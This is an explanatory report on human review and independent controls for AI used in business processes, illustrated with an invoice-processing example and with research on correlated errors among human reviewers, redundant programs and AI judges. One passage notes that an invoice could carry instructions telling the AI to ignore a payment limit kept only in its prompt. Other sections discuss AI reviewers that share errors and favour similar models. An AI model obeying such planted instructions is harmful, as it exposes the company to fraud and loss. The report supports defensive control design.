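# Independent controls and human oversight for AI in important business processes

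## What an AI changes in a business process, and what it means to check it

A business process is a sequence of steps that an organisation repeats to reach a result, such as paying suppliers, deciding insurance claims or closing the monthly accounts. Companies now hand some of these steps to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which draft, score, recommend and sometimes carry out the work. They usually name human review as the safeguard against the systems' mistakes. Accountants have designed checks on business processes for generations, and psychologists have studied for decades how people behave when a machine has already given an answer. Work from both fields is relevant to whether that safeguard works.

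The change is well under way in accounts payable, the department that pays a company's suppliers. CPO Rising's *The State of AP 2026 Pt. 1* (2026) surveyed 194 leaders in accounts payable and finance and found that nearly six in ten organisations were using or piloting AI. Two software vendors sponsored the survey, so the figure may be too high. Forrester's *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026* reports that in specific uses AI can now do the department's work from start to finish with minimal human intervention.

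### An invoice, an AI and a clerk

Suppose a company receives several thousand supplier invoices a month, mostly as PDF files. An AI system extracts the supplier's name, the net amount, the tax and the total. It assigns the expense to a ledger account, such as freight or repairs, compares the invoice with the purchase order, and recommends paying or holding the invoice. A clerk looks at the result and approves the payment, which goes out in the next payment run.

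The AI can influence this process in several ways, of which the recommendation is the most visible. It supplies data by turning the PDF into fields that every later step uses. It ranks invoices by apparent risk, so that some reach the top of the clerk's queue and others sit in a batch that the clerk approves together. It recommends an account and a payment. It acts if the company lets it post entries or release money without waiting for the clerk. It also explains its own action when it adds a line such as "amount matches purchase order", which the clerk may take as evidence although the same system produced it.

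COSO, a body of five accounting and auditing associations, has a framework for internal control that many companies use. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) divides the uses of generative AI more finely, into eight types, from extracting data to carrying out multi-step tasks, because a mistake at an early step carries through to all the later ones.

Much of the decision has already been made before the clerk checks it, including which figure on the page is the tax and which purchase order belongs to the invoice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a recommendation often rests on a series of intermediate steps the system has already taken. If a person accepts the output mainly because an automated system produced it, the EDPS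 regards the process as effectively automated.

### Controls, and what makes one independent

A control is a step meant to prevent an error or to detect and correct it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, distinguishes controls by timing in the 2025 edition of its *Federal Internal Control Standards*, known as the Green Book. A preventive control acts before the unwanted event, and a detective control acts after it. The clerk's approval is preventive because it comes before the payment. A colleague's monthly comparison of the ledger with the supplier's statement is detective. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they are generally the most cost-efficient, and notes that the effectiveness of a detective control depends on how quickly someone acts on what it finds.

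Segregation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person or system can both carry out a transaction and approve it. GAO describes this division in terms of people, with one authorising a transaction, another recording it and another reviewing it. An AI does not fit this scheme well. In the invoice example, one system produces the extracted figures, the account, the match and the recommendation, and the clerk may have nothing else on the screen, even though the duties look divided on an organisation chart because the clerk holds a separate power to approve. COSO adds a division that paper processes did not need, between the people who can configure the AI and those who approve or review its outputs.

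An independent control does not rely on the AI's output, data, settings or explanation, so it can still work when the AI is wrong. The clearest example is re-performance, which means doing the work again from the source records without using the AI's answer, then comparing the results. Auditors have long used this technique. The PCAOB, the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, defines it in *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, as "the independent execution of procedures or controls" that company staff originally performed.

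COSO compares two ways of using AI to match accounting entries to supporting documents. In the first, the AI does the matching and management approves the posting using only the AI's output. In the second, the AI suggests matches, but the person responsible performs the matching again, for all the items or for a sample. A person approves the posting in both cases, but COSO counts only the first as reliance on the AI, and expects stronger evidence in that case that the AI itself works.

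Human oversight, which is different from independence, means that people have the task and the power to check, change or stop what an automated system does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that an organisation has to assign this work deliberately, and that oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. A clerk who is allowed to reject any invoice but sees only the fields that the AI filled in exercises human oversight without being an independent control. A program that compares the bank details on a payment with a supplier register that the AI cannot alter is an independent control, even though no human is involved. Even a clerk with full authority and access to every document may practise rubber-stamp review, approving cases without examining them closely enough to find an error.

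### When the reviewer looks

The company can have its clerk check invoices at different points in the process. With review before each action, the clerk must approve every invoice before it is paid. No payment goes out unseen, but the clerk must look at thousands of invoices, nearly all of them correct, with little time for each.

When people review only exceptions, the system handles most invoices alone and sends the rest to a person. COSO describes an AI that posts reconciliations automatically when its confidence in a match exceeds a tested threshold and no policy rule blocks the posting. Everything else goes to a queue, with enough context for a reviewer to judge it. This lets reviewers concentrate on doubtful cases. But the AI also helps decide which of its own outputs a person will see, and it can be wrong with high confidence. The EDPS's list of common false assumptions about oversight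 includes the belief that automated systems will hand unusual cases to people.

In a sample review, the clerk or an auditor closely examines some of the invoices that have already been paid. The review is too late to prevent those payments, but it can include invoices that the AI processed without any sign of doubt. The PCAOB distinguishes sampling from selecting specific items, such as large or suspicious ones, and does not let auditors project results from specific items to the whole population. By the same logic, checking the exception queue, however carefully, does not let a company estimate the error rate among invoices that never entered it.

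### One wrong invoice, or one fault behind many

Some errors are isolated, as when a smudge on a scan turns a 3 into an 8 but the next invoice is read correctly. A recurring error comes from one fault that produces the same kind of wrong output in many cases.

Suppose a supplier's invoices used to show a single figure for tax but now show the tax beside each of five items. On an invoice for 1,000 plus 200 tax, the AI takes the 40 beside the first item as the total tax and books the other 160 as part of the cost. The total is still 1,200, so the supplier receives the right sum and has no reason to complain. But if the company can reclaim the tax, it reclaims 160 too little on this and every similar invoice from that supplier.

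The example is invented, but people who build these systems know the weakness. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025), a comparison of two extraction methods, lists suppliers' own templates and regional tax formats among the areas where further training could make the models more accurate. In a similar illustrative case from COSO, an AI misread the unfamiliar wording of a new supplier template as "no discount". The team restored the discount, set up automatic flags for new templates, and scheduled a quarterly day for checking extraction across all active suppliers.

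That response both corrects a case and finds the fault behind it. A clerk who notices the 40, types in 200 and approves the invoice has only corrected the case. A colleague who meets the same mistake on another invoice next week may not notice it. GAO similarly says that corrective action may address either the event that occurred or the deficiency in the process that led to it. Gaube and colleagues assign the two jobs to different layers of oversight. In their medical example, a radiologist who corrects one patient's report works in the real-time layer, while a designer who watches for declining accuracy over many cases, and eventually retrains the system, works in the systemic layer.

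Correcting the invoice and finding the fault require different information. The clerk needs the PDF, while whoever looks for the fault needs to see corrections grouped by supplier and date, with reasons attached, and needs the authority to change the system or have it changed. Either job can be done without the other. Clerks might correct all of the supplier's invoices for a year and leave the fault in place. An auditor who examines one paid invoice in fifty might notice a wrong tax figure and trace it to the new layout, but the earlier invoices would stay wrong until someone went back to correct them.

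### Review as a detection task

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses the reviewer's work using signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception. The reviewer looks for cues that an output is wrong and steps in when the cues seem strong enough. Each output is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either intervenes or does not, which gives four possible results. Here are the four results for an imaginary clerk who checks 1,000 invoices, of which the AI got 50 wrong.

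| | AI output wrong | AI output right |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk stops or changes it | 40 caught | 20 false alarms |
| Clerk lets it through | 10 missed | 930 correctly approved |

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes, here 20 of 950, or about 2%. The override rate is the share of all outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes, here 60 of 1,000, or 6%.

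Only the override rate is easy to observe in daily work, because a manager can count changes in the system's log. It is also the least informative of the three. Another clerk might also change 60 invoices, 10 that were wrong and 50 that were right. The override rate would again be 6%, but the catch rate would be 20%. To fill in the bottom row of the table, someone has to establish the right answer for invoices that the clerk let through.

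A reviewer who becomes more suspicious can catch more errors, but will also raise more false alarms. Better cues can help the reviewer catch more errors while raising fewer false alarms. Gaube and colleagues break monitoring into whether the relevant information is available, whether the reviewer notices it, and whether the reviewer interprets it correctly. A clerk who cannot open the original invoice lacks the information needed to find the missing 160, however diligent they are.

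Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes it more briefly as over-reliance on AI outputs and discusses its explicit mention in the EU's AI Act. Under the longer definition, a clerk who approves the wrong tax with the PDF open beside the AI's fields shows automation bias, while one who can see only the AI's fields is uninformed. A company that wants to help both clerks has to do different things for each.

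People can also trust an AI too little. After seeing a system make a mistake, they may reject its good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview by researchers in the field, reports that people both over-rely and under-rely on AI, and that reviewers sometimes introduce errors into correct outputs. In its hypothetical example, a diagnostic tool is right in 90% of cases and the doctors supervising it are right in 80%. A doctor who overrode the tool at every disagreement would reduce its accuracy to 80%. Reading a tax figure off an invoice is easier than making a diagnosis, and a clerk who looks will nearly always get it right. With invoices, the difficulty is getting clerks to keep looking when the AI has usually been correct.

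### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of that difficulty is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses chemical plants and aircraft cockpits. It argues that designers who consider the human operator unreliable automate whatever they can, then leave the operator to watch the machine and do the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Having operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

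Operators also lose skill when they no longer run the process by hand, yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. The company also installs the machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well, which she called an impossible task. She did not favour keeping people alert by artificially making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it.

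Thirty years later, the case studies in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* showed that technology had become faster and more reliable, but the same ironies remained. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) restates the last of these ironies for AI: people end up overseeing the system that was meant to overcome their imperfections.

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, with no experiment of its own, and not all of it applies to office work. The operators she discussed had to judge a process as it changed. An invoice doesn't change while a clerk checks it, and the clerk can add up the tax by hand in a minute, so the re-performance she ruled out for fast computer decisions is still possible in accounts payable. But if clerks reworked every invoice from the source, the company would lose much of the time it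 bought the AI to save.

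## Why two checks can miss the same error

A company that cannot afford to have clerks rework every invoice can add a second check instead. A supervisor might approve what the clerk has approved, or a second AI system might read the output of the first. If one check misses an error with probability q₁ and the other independently misses it with probability q₂, both miss it with probability q₁ × q₂. The imaginary clerk who let through 10 of 50 wrong invoices missed 20% of them. If a supervisor also misses 20%, independently of the clerk, only 4% should get past both.

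The multiplication is correct only if the misses are statistically independent, meaning that the supervisor is no more likely to miss an error the clerk has missed than to miss any other error. Independent controls don't necessarily meet this condition. A control can use its own data, work without relying on the AI, and still tend to miss the same errors as another control.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two or more checks fail for the same reason. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because the same vibration impaired all three channels of a triplicated system. When human reviewers miss the same error, the shared reason can be much less obvious. The error may simply be hard for anyone to see.

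### Errors that are hard for everyone

The theory comes from software for aircraft and other safety-critical systems. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version and uses the majority answer. The software engineering blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and reports that people are trying it again now that AI has made extra versions cheap to produce.

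Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what happens when some inputs are harder than others. They gave each input a number, the share of all possible programmers whose version would fail on it. The same reasoning applies to review. Let q(x) be the share of all possible reviewers who would miss error x, and pick two reviewers at random who work separately. Both miss that particular error with probability q(x) × q(x), so for any single error the multiplication is right. But the company does not know which error will come next, and has to average over all of them:

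probability that both miss = mean of q²

The variance of a quantity is the mean of its squares minus the square of its mean. Rearranging gives Eckhardt and Lee's result:

mean of q² = (mean of q)² + variance of q

The first term on the right is the probability that both checks would miss an error if they were independent. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if every error is equally hard to spot. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, equally likely condition. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give.

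The gap is small because the coins' behaviour varies little. Invoice errors may vary much more. Suppose 90% of an AI's errors are easy to see, such as a total with a digit missing, and each reviewer misses them with probability 0.05. The other 10% look plausible, like the wrong tax figure of 40, and each reviewer misses them with probability 0.95. The average miss rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14. If the two reviewers' misses were independent overall, both would miss 0.14², or 2.0%, of the errors. They actually both miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.95² = 0.0925, or 9.3%.

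| Reviewers, one after another | Errors that escape all of them if misses are independent | Errors that escape all of them in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 9.3% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| 10 | about 3 in a billion | 6.0% |

The second reviewer mostly catches easy errors that the first missed. About two thirds of the errors that reach the second reviewer are plausible ones, so someone who misses 14% of errors in general misses 66% of those that get past the first reviewer. Further reviewers of the same kind catch very few more.

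Even when the average miss rate is low, multiplying the miss rates of two checks can give the wrong joint rate, because the size of the error depends on how much the miss rate varies across inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's calculations, a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Using five versions with a majority vote cut failures about a hundredfold, but the reduction would have been more than a hundred thousandfold if the versions had failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion took seventeen versions, compared with five under independence. Adding versions also makes a wrong majority more likely on inputs that more than half of all programmers would get wrong.

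Eckhardt and Lee invented the distributions of difficulty for these calculations because nobody had measured one, and the 90/10 split above is also invented. In their model, the programmers work separately, but a supervisor who can see that the clerk has approved an invoice may check it less closely, which would further increase the share of errors that both miss.

### Separately written programs that failed together

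Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program was for a simplified missile-defence system and had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 test cases. Then they ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

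Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, we would expect only about 126 joint failures, given how often each program failed on its own.

The causes were ordinary mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does with a computer's rounded numbers. More than one programmer forgot one of the two possible arrangements when testing whether three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which researchers had already cleaned up after an earlier experiment. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and students from both universities made them. The students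 gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, largely as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's model.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

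They concluded only that extra versions may bring less benefit than independence implies, not that they are useless. Field experience has not settled how much less. Airbus used separately written programs in several aircraft, while Boeing decided against them for its 777. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, knew of no catastrophic failure traced to design faults in such software, but found too little published data to say how much the extra versions had contributed.

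### Checks that work in different ways

Eckhardt and Lee's two reviewers come from the same population, so an error that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Let q_A(x) be the probability that method A misses error x, and q_B(x) the same for method B. Then:

probability that both miss = (mean of q_A) × (mean of q_B) + covariance of q_A and q_B

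The covariance is positive if the errors that are hard for A tend to be hard for B as well, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the pair does better than independence would predict. If one method is used twice, the covariance becomes a variance, which cannot be negative. Littlewood showed in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that redundant hardware can in theory also do better than independence would predict.

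This may be difficult to achieve with whole programs, but it looks more practical for checks. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) showed this with data from railway signalling. In the experiment, some students looked for faults by reading the code and others by running tests. Each student examined two programs, each containing eight faults that the researchers had planted. Some faults were much easier to find by one method than by the other. In the second program, 94% of the testers missed one fault that only 15% of the code readers missed, and 81% of the readers missed another that only 28% of the testers missed.

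| Faults expected to escape both checks | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Two people read the code | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two people run tests | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One person reads, one runs tests | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In the second program the covariance was negative, and the mixed pair did better than it would have if the misses were independent. In the first program the covariance was slightly positive, but the mixed pair still did better than two checks of the same kind. Littlewood and colleagues also proved a more general result: if two applications of A would be as effective as two applications of B, one of each is always better than either, regardless of how the misses are related. The condition matters because pairing a good method with a poor enough one can be worse than using the good one twice.

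The researchers calculated the combined figures from the share of students who missed each fault, rather than by having anyone check a program twice. There were only sixteen faults, and the final data cover 63 of the 88 students recruited. The reasoning applies to invoices, but the exact percentages do not. Two clerks who both look at the AI's fields are like two code readers, while a clerk paired with a program that recalculates the tax is closer to the mixed team.

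### Many chances to notice one fault

A recurring error might seem easier to catch than an isolated one, since reviewers meet it again and again. Return to the AI that misreads a supplier's new tax layout. Suppose the fault affects a share p of all invoices, and a reviewer who looks at an affected invoice catches the error with probability d. The chance that a randomly chosen invoice is affected and the reviewer catches it is p × d. If the reviewer examines n invoices, and each gives a separate chance, then:

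probability of at least one catch = 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

If an error affects 2% of invoices and the reviewer recognizes it in 80% of the affected invoices they examine, a review of 200 invoices has a 96% chance of catching it at least once. If the reviewer recognizes it in only 5%, the chance falls to 18%. If this kind of error always looks plausible to the reviewer, the chance is zero, however many invoices they examine.

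The formula also overstates the chance of a catch because a clerk who does not know that the supplier now lists tax by item will probably be as wrong about the two-hundredth invoice as about the first. Suppose half of all clerks know what to look for and catch 80% of these errors, while the other half never catch any. The average catch rate is 40%, and with that average the formula gives an 80% chance of at least one catch in 200 invoices. But a company that employs one clerk, drawn at random, has a chance of only about 48%, because half the time its clerk will never catch the error. This is Eckhardt and Lee's effect again, but here the variation is between reviewers, so having the same clerk check more invoices does not average it out.

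A fault that nobody catches even once gives the company no reason to start looking for it.

### Whether the reviewers have time

The catch rate also depends on how long a reviewer can spend on each case. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the limit on review capacity as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the time needed to review one properly, and C is the time the reviewers have. Suppose a company receives 4,000 invoices a month and a proper check takes three minutes, or 200 hours in total. If its clerks have only 120 hours, either 1,600 invoices go unreviewed or each invoice gets less than two minutes.

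In both cases the overall catch rate falls, and the company may not notice. If a share p of V outputs is wrong and reviewers catch a share d of the errors, they catch V × p × d errors and miss V × p × (1 − d). Naito points out that an organisation sees and reacts to the errors it catches, while the errors it misses increase unseen as volume rises. He cites research on patent examiners, whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less likely to be valid.

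Naito also argues that hiring cannot keep up if the workload grows at a compound rate. At 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers offsets only 2.6 years of growth. He describes the model as theoretical and uncalibrated, and limits it to fields such as patents and peer review, where anyone can submit and no mechanical check can determine whether the work is right. The growth argument fits accounts payable poorly because a company's invoice volume depends on what it buys, but the inequality itself applies anywhere.

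Together, the capacity limit and the formula for recurring errors show that checking a sample thoroughly can catch an error that a quick look at every item would miss. Suppose a clerk has 20 hours for 2,400 invoices. Thirty seconds each is enough to look at all of them on the screen, but not to open the original PDFs, and without the PDFs the clerk can't see that the tax figure is wrong. The chance of finding the fault is zero. If the clerk instead spends three minutes on each of 400 randomly chosen invoices, with the PDF open and a catch rate of 80%, the chance is over 99%. However, the other 2,000 then go out with no human check, including any that contain an obvious isolated error.

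### Do AI reviewers miss different errors?

A second AI model can read every invoice and its PDF for very little money, which seems to remove the time limit. How much protection it adds depends on the covariance, that is, on whether it tends to fail on the same invoices as the first model.

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and most document-processing AI, make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly longer lists of options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Errors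 were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to judge others. A judge marks a wrong answer correct when it would give the same answer itself, so the judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models. In a company, a model that checks another model's work would likewise approve an error if both had misread something in the same way.

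The 60% figure is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. People would also tend to choose the same wrong answer if a question had one tempting wrong option. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a measure that adjusts for chance agreement, and also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. The AI judges in the study favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

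Even very different kinds of model can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared a fast classifier called Jev, which returns only probabilities, with three LLMs that reason before they answer. All four judged answers, essays and dialogues against written criteria that people had also applied. On the errors about which Jev was most confident, 96% of the LLM verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with the 50% expected if the errors were independent. The researchers also simulated a form of exception review, in which Jev's confident verdicts stand and an LLM decides the doubtful ones. Even with cut-offs chosen in hindsight, this was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

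On most of the rating scales, Jev and the LLMs all gave lower marks than the human raters. Some of these differences may not be errors in the usual sense, because the raters may have followed conventions that nobody had written down. Whether an invoice shows 200 in tax does not depend on such conventions, so checks on invoices could share fewer errors.

### Two tests with planted errors

Two recent experiments come closer to what a company would do. Both used planted errors, which are errors inserted on purpose to see whether a reviewer finds them.

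*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 pieces of AI-written work, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The model that had written the work reviewed it in a fresh session, and models from other companies also reviewed it. Two reviews by the original model found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%). One review by the original model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%).

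The mixed pair did clearly better, as Littlewood and Miller's theory allows, but the two models' misses were still not independent. The original model found 56 errors in its review and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 errors, but both missed 65.

Song could not tell whether the gain came from using a different model or a better one. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. A small, cheap model from another company did no better than the original model. The headline result also comes from one of the more favourable combinations of runs. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, while pairs of reviews by the original model found 30.0% to 42.7%.

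The scoring is also weak because a program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors by location and keywords, and Song did not check the matches by hand. The errors were described in Korean, but many of the original model's reviews were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors that model found. About seven in ten of each reviewer's comments matched no planted error, although some may have pointed to real defects.

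In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems, counting different settings of the same model as separate systems. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all eleven together found 93. Running the same model three times found no errors that a single run had missed, but adding different systems helped a great deal. Litvak therefore considers pooling models a powerful way to find problems.

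However, all eleven systems missed the remaining seven of the hundred errors. If they had missed errors independently, fewer than one error in 6,000 would have escaped them all. All seven missed errors were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something the paper needed. In one paper, he removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. No system flagged the omission, though a careful human reviewer might well have.

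Litvak did not measure false alarms. The eleven systems together made over 3,600 comments on ten papers, and sorting the good from the bad would again take up reviewers' time. An AI judge decided which comments matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions. Nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. Companies have since released stronger models than the ones in either test, and the individual scores will become outdated sooner than the finding that some errors are missed by every system.

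### Checking text against text

Omissions are hard to find because nothing on the page is wrong. A reviewer has to know from another source what should have been there. Zietsman (2026) makes a similar argument about software. A second model that receives only the first model's code can judge whether the code is consistent and sensible, but it can't check whether the code does what it was supposed to do, because it has no statement of what that was.

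In the invoice example, the AI recorded a cost of 1,160, tax of 40 and a total of 1,200. The figures add up and the total matches the purchase order, as the AI notes in its explanation. A second model that reads only these fields would find no discrepancy. If it also reads the PDF, it might notice the other four tax amounts, or it might misread the unfamiliar layout in the same way. Checking the tax rate would reveal the error, because tax of 40 on 1,160 is about 3.4% and the correct rate on this invoice is 20%. The correct rate is set by law, so it doesn't depend on either model.

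A model brings some outside knowledge from its training. Zietsman planted bugs in short programs and asked AI models to review the code without a specification. Claude, Anthropic's model, found all five textbook bugs every time. The results were less consistent when the code broke a rule specific to one field. In a program for interpolating interest rates, Claude missed the bug in all five attempts and each time instead raised a concern about how the data were sorted.

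A further test used four models, two of them related. In five attempts each, none detected that a program broke a medical coding rule about which diagnosis may be listed first. Another program had swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini caught this every time, while Claude repeatedly stated the swapped figures as the official rule. Using a different model helped there only because that model happened to have learned the rule. Automated tests written from the rules caught every bug.

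Zietsman acknowledges that those tests had an unfair advantage because whoever wrote them knew where the bugs were. Each round also used only five programs, chosen to test the argument. In Song's results, by contrast, the strongest reviewer did about equally well with or without the original request for the work, and the weaker ones scored slightly better without it, though Song did not test whether those differences were more than chance. But a request to write a tutorial rarely contains the facts that the tutorial should get right, so giving a reviewer the request is a poor substitute for giving it a tax table or a coding manual.

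The most troublesome cases for a company involve rules that no model can have learned, such as a discount agreed privately with one supplier. If the AI leaves out the discount, the invoice, the extracted fields and the explanation may all agree. Additional models could check all three and find nothing wrong, because the discount appears only in the contract.

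## Which checks should stay outside the AI system

Catching a discount that appears only in the contract requires comparing the invoice with the contract itself. Accountants and bank supervisors have long had to decide which other checks need their own source of information, and they have done so mostly from experience. Their standards record how earlier frauds and failures got through, but rarely rest on experiments. Neither COSO nor the US bank supervisors report a test comparing companies that follow their advice with companies that don't. Their advice is strongest as a list of ways a process can fail.

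### Outputs as claims

COSO's February 2026 guidance says that because generative AI can be confidently wrong, controls should treat its outputs as "claims requiring validation, rather than as facts to accept by default". An AI's statement that an invoice matches a purchase order is like a supplier's statement that the goods arrived. It may well be true, but the company needs evidence from another source.

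Whether the company has that evidence depends on what the approver looked at. COSO uses "reliance" for approving an entry based only on the AI's match, and "non-reliance" for matching all the entries, or a sample, again. When a company relies on the AI, COSO expects it to document the prompt, configuration and model version, justify how it chose its samples, and show how it resolved exceptions.

The distinction is less clear-cut when an accountant re-performs only a sample, because the company still relies on the AI when it posts the remaining entries. If a fault affects 2% of entries, a random sample of 25 has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 100 has an 87% chance. COSO leaves the sample size to the company, so "non-reliance" can mean anything from rechecking every entry to rechecking a handful.

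### Source records

Re-performance requires source records. For an invoice, these are the original PDF, the purchase order, the contract and the register of suppliers' bank details. A clerk can use them to catch a misread figure right away, and an auditor can redo the work from them a year later.

The protection disappears if the AI can write to the records. If it updates the supplier register from the invoices it reads, a forged invoice with new bank details will change the register, and the program that compares payments with the register will report no mismatch. A company that keeps the extracted fields but throws away the PDFs has a similar problem, because anyone who checks later can only compare the AI's output with itself.

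A record that the AI can't alter may still be out of date or incomplete. In one of COSO's examples, a finance team's AI forecast cash flow using payment terms from an old customer contract. The team now requires its forecasting models to take payment terms from a current, vetted repository. In another, a freight carrier changed its data format and fuel surcharges disappeared from the cost reports. The company added a nightly routine that compares the fields it expects with the fields it receives. Because someone has listed the expected fields in advance, this simple program can catch an omission, the kind of error that all eleven AI systems in Litvak's test missed.

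### Authority to pay and hard limits

An AI that prepares payments does not need the power to release them. The company can leave that power with a clerk, or with ordinary code that applies fixed rules. The code might refuse payments above a set amount unless a second person approves them, payments to a bank account that changed in the past week, and payments beyond a daily total. These rules don't check whether an invoice is right, so a wrong tax figure of 40 would pass all of them. But they cap the loss from a large error or fraud, even if nobody foresaw its cause.

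What an AI system is allowed to do may matter more than how advanced it is. In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, issued *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners named after the US government's new term for AI. The OCC observes that a simple rules-based agent authorized to initiate transactions could pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

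A limit is not independent if the AI supplies the facts used to apply it. If purchases above 10,000 need a second approval, and the AI decides whether three invoices for 4,000 each belong to one purchase, the AI effectively decides whether the limit applies. A limit that exists only in the AI's prompt is even weaker. COSO warns that malicious inputs can hijack a process, and an outsider could write an invoice that instructs the AI to ignore the limit.

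US securities law requires hard limits of this kind under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. The rule applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or give their customers that access. Before orders reach the market, a broker must block any that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear erroneous. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. SEC staff add in their guidance that only authorised persons may have access to the trading systems and that surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately.

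The exceptions are narrow. According to the National Law Review, a broker may hand specific regulatory controls to a client only if the client is also a broker, is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account. A broker may use another company's risk software, but must keep exclusive control of it and investigate it rather than rely only on the vendor's assurances.

The SEC's market access rule did not prevent Knight Capital's controls from failing on 1 August 2012. A coding defect stopped the broker's order router from detecting when it had filled an order. The router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, puts the loss at $460 million. Knight had a risk-monitoring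 tool but had not linked it to order entry, so orders continued after the firm passed its capital limit.

Advisor.ca reported that the SEC also found Knight had no adequate control just before orders left for the market, such as a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entered. That comparison would have exposed the fault even if nobody understood the defect. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

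Some brokers still let others control their limits. *Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, describes firms that let a trading venue set their financial thresholds unilaterally, or that use vendors' controls without understanding them. Nobody has compared similar brokers with and without the rule, so it is unclear how many losses it has prevented. The Knight case shows that a limit can register a problem without being connected to anything that can stop it.

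### Changes to prompts, thresholds and models

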